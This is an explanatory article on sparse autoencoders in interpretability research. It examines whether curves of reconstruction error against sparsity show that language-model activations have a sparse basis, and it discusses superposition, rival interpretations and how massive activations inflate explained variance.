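# What sparsity–reconstruction curves can show about a sparse basis in neural activations

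## Sparse autoencoders and the curve of reconstruction against L0

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use these autoencoders to look for the concepts inside language models. They usually grade an autoencoder by how few directions it needs and how closely the sum matches the original state. Plotting one measure against the other gives a curve. Researchers first drew these curves to compare autoencoder designs, but many people now also read them as evidence about the larger network. They reason that if a few directions are enough to rebuild its internal states, the network may store its concepts that way. It is much less obvious that the curves can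 support this inference than that they can be used to compare designs.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, an activation between layers has 2,304 numbers. One can picture it as an arrow in 2,304-dimensional space.

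A direction in that space can stand for a concept. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this idea. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and an activation is the sum $\sum_i a_i W_i$, where $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but they must add together linearly to form the activation.

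If feature directions had to be perpendicular, 2,304 dimensions could hold at most 2,304 features, and a language model plausibly needs many more. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

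In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a simple projection gives 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can discard the negative values and filter out the small positive ones. But if the two features on either side of a third are both fully on, the projection gives 0.62 for the absent third feature and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Superposition therefore works only if such collisions are rare, which requires that few features be active at once.

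These results come from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The hypothesis does offer an explanation for something already seen in real networks, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) give superposition as a possible cause in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

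### The autoencoder, step by step

If superposition holds, activations are sparse sums over a hidden list of directions, and one can try to recover the list. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces this mathematical problem to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding and through the later field of dictionary learning, which is where the word "dictionary" for the list comes from. People loosely call a dictionary a sparse basis when every activation needs only a few of its entries. Such a dictionary usually has far more entries than the space has dimensions, so it isn't strictly a basis.

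The autoencoder handles one activation $x$ at a time. First the encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score for each unit of the autoencoder, or latent. Then a sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder holds one direction $d_j$ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's surviving score and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset:

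$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training adjusts the matrices, the biases and the directions to make a loss small over a very large sample of activations. In most designs the loss has this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Some designs add a third term to revive "dead" latents that no longer activate.

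This loss doesn't measure meaning or how the network later uses the activation. Many papers still call the autoencoder's latents "features", but when reading the curves it is important to distinguish latents from features, which are directions that the network itself uses.

Other algorithms solve the dictionary learning problem more thoroughly than a sparse autoencoder does. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* partly because it can handle very large samples (they used 8 billion activations from a one-layer model) and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the network itself can't access. A single pass through an encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. Part of the reconstruction error therefore comes from the encoder's limited power.

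The designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule:

- The original design, which Bricken and colleagues used, applies a ReLU (negative scores become zero) and an L1 penalty, meaning that $S(z)$ is the sum of the scores.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4 with 16 million latents, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and needs no penalty at all.
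- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than 80; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes any score below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.
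- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries together, so that the first few latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set.

Much of this variety comes from attempts to fix one flaw in the L1 penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the scores as well as their number, so training pushes all of them below the values that would reconstruct best, an effect called shrinkage. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by splitting the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are on, and the other determines how large they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first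 part.

### L0, width and explained variance

L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on an input, and width is the number of latents in the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use settings that are fairly typical of current practice. They train dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with a width of 73,728 (32 times the activation dimension) and L0 values from 80 to 320.

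The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a reconstruction that always returns $\bar{x}$. The fraction is called the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. Some papers plot the same quantity as normalised mean squared error.

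A small example uses four activations in three dimensions: (6, 6, 3), (5, 0, 1), (0, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 5). Their average is (3, 3, 3), and their squared distances from it are 18, 17, 10 and 9, with a mean of 13.5. The first dictionary has width three and consists of the coordinate axes. The second adds a fourth direction, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which also has length one and points in the same direction as the first activation. The offset is zero for both. The table gives the results of picking the best latents for each activation.

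| Dictionary | Latents allowed | L0 | Mean squared error | FVU | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three axes | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| Three axes | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Axes plus fourth direction | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Axes plus fourth direction | 2 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With one axis per activation, the reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean activation every time, so explained variance is negative. Adding the extra direction lowers the FVU at L0 = 1 from 1.11 to 0.28, and almost all of the reduction comes from the one activation it fits. In the last row, L0 is 1.75 because that activation uses one latent and the others use two.

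If three latents can be active, the axes alone reconstruct all four activations exactly, as they would any other point with non-negative coordinates. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction also becomes trivial in full-size autoencoders as the number of active latents, $k$, approaches the dimension of the activations, so they analyze how error scales only for small $k$. An L0 value therefore means little without the dimension of the activations.

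### Drawing the frontier

Each trained autoencoder gives one point on the plot, its L0 and its error on fresh text. To get a curve, researchers fix the design and the width and train again at several levels of sparsity. They set $k$ in a TopK design, but in an L1 or JumpReLU design they vary $\lambda$, which controls L0 only indirectly. The line through the best points is the frontier, the lowest error that this method reached at each L0 with this width. Many papers instead plot downstream loss on the vertical axis, meaning the network's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

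To compare two designs, researchers plot their curves together and see which one is lower. Where the L0 values don't match, they have to estimate the missing points. Gao and colleagues interpolated between their points, while Bussmann, Leask and Nanda criticize an earlier JumpReLU comparison for matching autoencoders whose L0 values differed significantly.

A wider dictionary also reaches a lower error more easily, because choosing a few latents from a longer list allows a closer fit. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is unfair. They found that error falls regularly as width grows, though their fitted formula includes some error that extra width does not remove. The Gated paper gave the older design 50% wider dictionaries to make up for the extra computation that the gated design needed in training.

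A frontier shows the best dictionaries that training found, which may be worse than the best possible ones. In the Gated paper, fidelity at some sites in the larger models did not rise steadily with L0, which the paper attributes to difficulties in training. A point at an FVU of 0.2 proves that some dictionary achieves that error at that L0, but a better one may exist. The designs of 2024 kept lowering the curve for the same networks.

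### From grading autoencoders to describing networks

The curve was originally used to compare autoencoder designs, and it works well for this. The Gated paper used it to show that the Gated design needed about half as many active latents as the older one for comparable fidelity. Gao and colleagues used it to show that, with 32,768 latents, TopK beat the ReLU design and roughly matched Gated. The JumpReLU paper describes a strand of research as an effort to "push out the Pareto frontier", the set of trade-offs where one quantity can improve only at the expense of the other. In all these comparisons, the autoencoders are given the same activations from the same network. Any structure in those activations, or lack of it, is common to both curves, so the designs can be compared correctly without knowing what that structure is.

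Researchers who published these curves were mostly careful about how they interpreted a good one. Gao and colleagues write that improving the frontier is not the end goal. They note that an infinitely wide dictionary using one latent per input could place a direction at every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The Matryoshka paper goes further and deliberately accepts a slightly worse curve, because its nested design makes gaps in general latents rarer. Pressure towards sparsity can cause such gaps. For instance, a latent that responds to female names may not respond to "Lily" because a separate latent represents that name.

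The other reading developed alongside this work. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they remained agnostic. By the end of the paper they were more confident that some version of superposition is true. Their reasons mainly concerned how many individual latents people could interpret and whether the latents' effects on the output matched the inputs that activated them. They discussed separately how much of the layer the dictionary reproduced, and warned readers to treat that figure with considerable caution.

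Later work relied more on the reconstruction score itself. According to Korznikov and colleagues, much of the evaluation literature assumes that good reconstruction under a hard limit on sparsity indicates recovery of the true features. The intuition is that a dictionary with the wrong directions would have a large error when only a few latents are active. This is a claim about the network, and it depends on the height of the curve, whereas the design comparisons needed only the gap between two curves.

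## What it means for a sparse basis to exist, and the argument from the curve

Someone who says that a network has a sparse basis could mean any of four things:

- (a) Reconstruction: some dictionary of width $m$ rebuilds the activations with an L0 of $k$ and an FVU of $e$.
- (b) Generation: every activation really is a sparse sum of fixed directions plus noise, $x = Da + n$. The columns of the matrix $D$ are the feature directions, the vector $a$ holds the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, and $n$ is the noise.
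- (c) Uniqueness: only one dictionary $D$ fits that description, apart from changes to the order and scale of its directions.
- (d) Use: the network's later layers compute with those directions.

Reconstruction is only about what a dictionary can approximate, while generation is about how the activations came to be. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale of six levels in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts a feature from the activation better than a guess made without it. At the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the network would do in situations not used to build the account. Shi, Li and colleagues warn that the levels don't form a chain in which one implies another, and neither do the four claims here. For example, a network could compute with one particular set of directions even if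 its activations alone were compatible with several dictionaries, because its weights would determine which directions it uses.

### Trivial fits and misleading ones

Every point on a frontier is an instance of the reconstruction claim, so the curve proves that claim directly. But without limits on $m$, $k$ and $e$, the claim is true of any data.

A dictionary with a direction for every activation, the limiting case that Gao and colleagues mention, satisfies it with an L0 of 1 and no error. Nobody could build such a dictionary for a real model, because covering the activations from new text, even approximately, would take a number of directions that grows exponentially with the dimension. But a very wide dictionary can partly approximate one.

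Any ordinary basis also works, as the three axes did in the earlier example. Latents can't be negative, so each axis needs two opposite directions. For Gemma-2-2B, this means a width of 4,608 and an L0 of at most 2,304. The same method would work just as well for a list of random numbers. If $e$ may be as high as 1, the fixed offset is enough without any latents.

The reconstruction claim is therefore only interesting when all three numbers are small enough that other data would have trouble matching them. Even then, generation doesn't follow. Suppose the activations lie evenly spread around a circle of radius one. With $m$ evenly spaced directions and a single latent per activation, the FVU is

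$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/m)}{2\pi/m}\right)$$

For points on a circle, the reconstruction error at an L0 of 1 is 0.05 with 8 directions, 0.013 with 16 and 0.003 with 32. The fit is excellent, but no fixed list of directions produced the circle. Position on the circle varies continuously, so the data do not determine a correct number of directions, and the number found depends on how many the researcher chooses to train.

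In the Apollo Research essay *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) describe the same thing for a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 tiny segments, only a few of them active at a time. Chughtai and Bushnaq report finding latents like this at the input to the first layer of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

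Another of their examples shows the difference between generation and uniqueness. A layer represents four objects, each blue or red and either square or circular, by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. A dictionary with the four directions blue, red, square and circle reconstructs each object with two latents. A dictionary of the same width with the directions blue square, red square, blue circle and red circle needs only one. Both reconstruct the objects exactly, so an autoencoder trained for sparsity will learn the combinations. If the later layers use colour and shape separately, the sparser dictionary is the wrong one. Lewis Smith's *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) gives a version with three colours and three shapes, in which a wide enough autoencoder could learn nine combinations instead of the six true directions.

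### The curve that a true sparse basis would give

If the generation claim is true, error should fall as L0 rises until L0 reaches the number of features that are really active. The curve should then bend and flatten at a floor set by the noise. Making the dictionary wider than the true number of features shouldn't reduce error further.

Suppose that 20 features are on in every activation, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that they contribute equally to 90% of the variance, with noise making up the other 10%. If a researcher had the true dictionary and always picked the best latents, each of the first 20 latents would lower FVU by 4.5 percentage points. Further latents could fit only the part of the noise that lay along them, so the curve would slope down very slightly after the twentieth.

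The first column of results in the table shows this case. The second column keeps 20 features per activation, but each contributes only 80% as much variance as the next stronger one. In the third, the features again contribute equal variance, but half of the activations have 10 features and the other half have 30. Every activation still gets the same number of latents. The figures leave out the small gain from fitting noise.

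| Latents per activation | FVU, 20 equal features | FVU, 20 unequal features | FVU, 10 or 30 equal features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The generation claim is exactly true in all three cases, and the dictionary is the right one, but only the first case has a sharp corner at 20. With unequal features, the curve flattens so gradually that the bend would be hard to locate. With a varying number of active features, the floor doesn't begin until 30, although the average number is still 20.

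Rare features make the prediction about width hard to test. A feature's share of the variance depends on how often it occurs, so adding one that appears on one token in ten million to the dictionary hardly changes the average error. If a network has a long tail of such features, the error will keep falling slowly as the dictionary grows, without visibly levelling off. Smith notes that researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents and then speculated that the model might contain orders of magnitude more features.

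Rare features are also slow to learn. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy networks that seemed to store features in superposition although they had enough dimensions for all of them. The effect disappeared when the networks were trained for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, because the rare features had appeared in too few batches during the shorter training. These networks were not autoencoders, but an autoencoder should have the same difficulty with features that appear only occasionally in its training data, and the unlearned features would raise the apparent floor.

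Correlated features move the bend. If two features nearly always occur together, one latent for their sum can represent both, so the learned dictionary can reach the floor at an L0 below the true one. Correlation also means that adding more latents than there are features can lower the L0. In Smith's example, going from six directions to nine lowers the L0 from 2 to 1, although there are only six features.

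The encoder can also distort the curve, even when it has the correct directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the last two point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly. The plot would show an L0 of 2 and no error, even though three features were on and the encoder gave the second a fifth of its real strength and missed the third.

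In a second example, the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder outputs only the first feature, at 0.3, which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. The first two directions, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, would have reconstructed the activation exactly. So the encoder can also add error that doesn't come from noise.

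Cui and colleagues prove that these problems go away in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never on together. Their proofs leave out biases and sparsity penalties, so they don't describe any current design exactly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result on synthetic data made from sparse sums, but doesn't conclude that recovery is impossible, since theory implies that sparse coding can recover such features. Shi and colleagues describe a case that no encoder could handle, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. When both are fully on, the activation is zero, just as when both are off.

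Smith also wrote in the comments on his essay that if a set of true features exists, there should perhaps be a "phase change" in the scaling graphs once an autoencoder is wide enough or well enough tuned. As far as he knew in 2024, nobody had found one, even in toy models, and this made him somewhat pessimistic about the stronger hypotheses. That may be a weak reason for pessimism, because researchers build toy models so that the generation claim holds. If the phase change can be missing there, its absence in a language model is only weak evidence against a sparse basis. A smooth, steadily falling curve isn't strong evidence for one either.

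### The argument as four premises

The inference from a good curve to a sparse basis needs at least these premises:

1. The fit is good: a few latents rebuild the activations with little error.
2. Data without a sparse basis would not fit so well.
3. The dictionary that fits is the true one.
4. What the dictionary leaves out is noise, or features that it has not learned yet.

The conclusion is that the network represents its concepts in a sparse basis and that the dictionary is at least a partial list of them.

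The first premise is the reconstruction claim with demanding numbers filled in. Anyone can read it off the plot, but it depends on explained variance being a good measure of fit. The second premise makes a good fit count as evidence that the activations were generated from a sparse basis. The plot contains no information about this premise, so researchers have to check it by finding out how other kinds of data would score.

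The word "true" in the third premise is ambiguous. It could refer to the directions that generated the activations or to the directions that the later layers use. Mathematical results give conditions under which a good enough fit identifies the generating directions. These results don't show which directions the later layers use, so a researcher who established uniqueness would still have to argue that the later layers use the directions identified.

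The fourth premise concerns the floor, the error that remains however wide the autoencoder is. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits the error of autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B with a curve that falls as width grows and then levels off above zero, much as Gao and colleagues had done for their own autoencoders. The generation claim predicts such a floor if the leftover part is noise. But Gao and colleagues speculated that activations might contain components with a denser structure than the latents can capture. Such components would also produce a floor, and the network could be using them even though no amount of extra width would turn them into sparse latents.

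### The curve as evidence

The same argument can be put in terms of probability, which makes it easier to see how much work the second premise does. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the activations have a sparse basis, $R$ a rival hypothesis and $C$ the observed curve. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(R \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(C \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a sparse basis and its rival are equally likely, and that a sparse basis would produce a curve this good 90% of the time. If the rival would do so 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and confidence in the sparse basis should rise from 50% to 60%. If the rival would do so only 3% of the time, the ratio is 30, and confidence should rise to about 97%. The curve is the same in both cases, so a researcher who doesn't know how often the rival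 would produce one this good can't tell which of these figures is closer to the right one.

The figure of 90% is also hard to justify. The claim that the activations have a sparse basis doesn't specify the number of features, how many are active at once or how much noise there is. With enough noise, the claim would be compatible with a poor curve too. A more specific hypothesis, such as 20 active features and 10% noise, would be easier to refute, and a curve that matched its prediction would support it more strongly.

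The relevant alternative explanations depend on the claim. For the claim that a sparse basis generated the activations, they include activations that lie on smooth curves, activations that vary mostly along a few directions that are always in use, and data with no structure beyond its overall spread, for which one can calculate the best possible score. For the claim that the basis is unique, the alternatives are other dictionaries with the same L0 and error.

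Explained variance cannot distinguish the use claim from a rival account in which the network produces exactly the same activations at some layer but its later layers use them differently. The plot of explained variance against L0 is the same under both accounts, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one, however good the fit. The use claim might still gain some indirect support if networks with sparse activations tend to compute with sparse features, but that tendency would need its own evidence. Downstream loss depends on the later layers, so it can distinguish some of these cases, though Shi and colleagues point out that a replacement can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

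### The superposition account

The main reasons for expecting networks to use directions come from how networks are built and how they learn, not from reconstruction scores. Elhage and colleagues argue that because a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, it can pick out a feature in a single step if that layer stores the feature as a direction. A feature stored in another format would take more layers to extract. They also suggest that directions make learning more efficient, because what a network learns about a direction can apply to inputs unlike the ones it has seen. So they expect most networks to have representations that decompose into features, with features as directions, but they think representations without superposition occur only some of the time.

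The generation and use claims are also known to hold in their toy networks. The researchers choose the features, the hidden vector is $Wx$ (where $x$ is the list of feature strengths), and the output layer applies $W^T$ to it, so the network reads each feature back along the same direction in which it stored it. Elhage and colleagues say that sparse structure is the "ground truth" of this model and not just a useful interpretation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since supported parts of this account with proofs, including upper and lower bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very sparse.

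Elhage and colleagues said they had no settled definition of a feature. Their working definition was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but they thought it was probably important not to commit to a definition too early. Without a settled definition, it is harder to say what would count as the true dictionary for a language model.

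The linear representation hypothesis, the usual name for the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, doesn't always include sparsity. Shi and colleagues define it as the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each weighted by some interpretable property of the input, which would allow thousands of properties to be present at once. Engels and colleagues include sparsity in the hypothesis and count the success of sparse autoencoders in explaining much of the variance as recent support for it, which is the plainest form of the inference from the curve. They also cite work that found directions for particular concepts by other methods and showed that changing them changes the model's behaviour. They cite evidence against the hypothesis too, such as the circular representations that researchers have found in Mistral and Llama models.

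### Weak and strong versions, and features of the activations

Smith distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some or many of the features a network uses are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or the vast majority are. The two often go under the same name. He thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis, but he doubts the strong one and argues that finding more examples of linear features does little to support it.

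His main reason is that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no part of it that represents the reason for that choice. He separates this from the further assumption that each direction has a simple meaning that people can understand in isolation. A network might contain something like a program's loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but no obvious counterpart in the text.

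This distinction matters most for the fourth premise. Under the weak hypothesis, the leftover part of the activation could contain anything, including things the network represents in another format, so a curve with an FVU of 0.2 would be unsurprising. The strong hypothesis requires the leftover part to be noise or directions the autoencoder hasn't learned. A good curve is therefore compatible with both hypotheses, and examining the remaining error is a better way to tell them apart. Smith doesn't think sparse autoencoders need the strong hypothesis to be useful, but he worries about plans to make AI systems safe by listing all their features and checking each one, because a list of directions would be incomplete if the network represented some things in other ways.

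Chughtai and Bushnaq criticize the use claim. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the data at a layer, from features of the model, which its computations rely on. A network's activations inherit a lot of structure from the input text or images, and a network of limited size can't use all of it. In their simplest case, a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but computes with them as if they were independent. The activations contain the curve, and an autoencoder would describe it, but the model doesn't use it.

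Their other case is the reverse, a feature that matters to the model but doesn't stand out in the activations. A layer with ten neurons receives a number and has to output its square, which it computes as a weighted sum of the neurons. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space therefore affects the output, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the direction that matters, so they expect an autoencoder trained on the ten neurons to miss it. They then imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that carries out 80,000 small calculations of this kind in overlapping sets of neurons. Many of the autoencoder's latents might look meaningful there, because each would relate to one of the calculations, but still not match the directions that affect the outputs.

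These thought experiments don't establish how often real networks behave this way. When a commenter said that the post contained no knockdown argument, one of its authors agreed and pointed to the "may be" in the title. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also reply that training tends to remove what a network doesn't need, so prominent structure is probably there for a reason. That is a reasonable assumption about training, but it needs evidence from the network's computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest decomposing several layers together, so that the effect of one layer on the next also has to be simple to describe in terms of the features, or decomposing the weights directly. In early 2025, they doubted that any public technique, in its basic form, could handle all of their examples.

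## How explained variance and downstream loss can mislead

Explained variance can make the first of the four premises, that a few latents rebuild the activations with little error, look better supported than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 latents, 64 of them active at a time, explains 99.6% of the variance in the activations, but only 86% of the variance that remains after removing a single direction from the 768-dimensional activation space.

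### How one direction can dominate the score

Explained variance is a weighted average over directions. Take any full set of perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squared error of a reconstruction is the sum of its squared errors along each direction, and the variance of the activations splits up in the same way. So

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the variance that lies along direction $i$, and $\text{FVU}_i$ is the fraction of that share which the reconstruction misses. If a direction holds 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out entirely costs 0.1 percentage points of explained variance, however much the network relies on it.

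The principal components are a convenient set of directions. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models they studied. They attribute this to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the activation on a small number of tokens. These values can be nearly the same regardless of the text, and they turn those tokens into "attention sinks", which draw attention from other positions.

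An autoencoder trained on squared error learns to reproduce PC1 almost exactly, because mistakes there are so expensive. The error is then nearly all in the other directions, and the FVU outside PC1 is approximately

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan tested this on TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents and a width four times the activation dimension. For each model, they trained several autoencoders from different random starting values on 5 million activations from Wikipedia text. They scored nine of the models on 200,000 new tokens, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2%. The table gives their results for six of the models. The last column is for autoencoders trained on activations with PC1 removed.

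| Model | Variance on PC1 | Explained variance | FVU outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1, with PC1 handled separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 0.217 | 0.215 |

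Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance in the table and also the largest error outside PC1. A reconstruction that kept only the average activation and each token's position along PC1 would explain 99.89% of Qwen's variance. The dictionary's 14,336 latents add less than 0.1 percentage points. On Gemma-2-9B the same reconstruction would explain about 69%, so the latents add far more there, even though the total explained variance is lower. Differences in explained variance between networks therefore mostly reflect how much of each network's variance lies along PC1.

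PC1 matters to the network. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the contributions of 141 of Qwen's latents, the prediction loss rose by about 6 nats, more than twice the model's normal loss of 2.5. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) But a position along one direction is only one number, so reproducing PC1 well is no evidence for a large dictionary of sparse features.

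The fit outside PC1 is worse than the headline scores, but still better than a principal-component baseline. Delisle and Tan compared the autoencoders with a reconstruction that picks the 64 most useful principal components for each token. Outside PC1, that reconstruction had an FVU of 0.36 on GPT-2, against 0.14 for the autoencoder, and 0.43 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.21. So the first premise holds in a weaker form: with 64 latents, these dictionaries explain roughly 67% to 89% of the variance outside PC1, depending on the model.

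### Handling the largest direction separately

For the last column of the table, Delisle and Tan subtracted each activation's PC1 component, trained the autoencoder on what remained, and added the component back to the output. In Qwen, this lowered the error outside PC1 by a third. It also reduced the extra prediction loss from replacing the real activation with the reconstruction, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by between 0.8% and 4.9%.

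The gain in Qwen seems to come from freeing latents that had been used to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations in Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along PC1. In Qwen, even ordinary tokens had about 27 such latents active. Delisle and Tan's threshold for alignment was low (a cosine of 0.1), so some of these latents may well have represented other things too. Still, an L0 of 64 doesn't mean 64 pieces of content if many of those latents are used to reconstruct one number. When Delisle and Tan allowed only 63 latents plus the separate PC1 value, Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement.

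A TopK autoencoder can use many latents for one direction because its loss doesn't penalize large scores. Suppose that an activation lies along PC1 and has length $a$, and that two latents point 80 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides. If each has a score of about $2.9a$, their sideways parts cancel and their sum is exactly the activation. Other pairs placed symmetrically about PC1 can also reconstruct it exactly, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions, and each training run can find a different one.

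Such pairs also distort the usual test of a latent's importance, which sets the latent to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In the example, removing both latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one leaves $8.3a^2$ because nothing cancels the other's sideways part. Such latents can therefore top the importance ranking. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. When PC1 was handled separately, the share of top-50 latents with a close match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

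Delisle and Tan got a similar improvement in GPT-2 by adding a small penalty on the size of the scores. The share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and the FVU outside PC1 from 0.1394 to 0.1387. A plot of error against L0 would hide the difference in recurrence, because the dictionaries trained with and without the penalty would be at almost the same point. Across the whole dictionary, agreement between runs was still only 44% to 68% with PC1 handled separately, so massive activations explain only part of the disagreement.

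### Scores for current open dictionaries

The effect on a published score depends on how the activations were prepared. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU in several public collections of dictionaries. The median ratio in Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) was 2.1, so a dictionary with a total FVU of 0.10 would typically miss about 21% of the variance outside PC1. The ratio was about 99 in Qwen Scope (2026). In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, it was between 1.02 and 1.05, so the difference is small enough to ignore.

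Very few tokens account for the Qwen Scope figure. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extremely large activations during training but didn't report the cutoff they used. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

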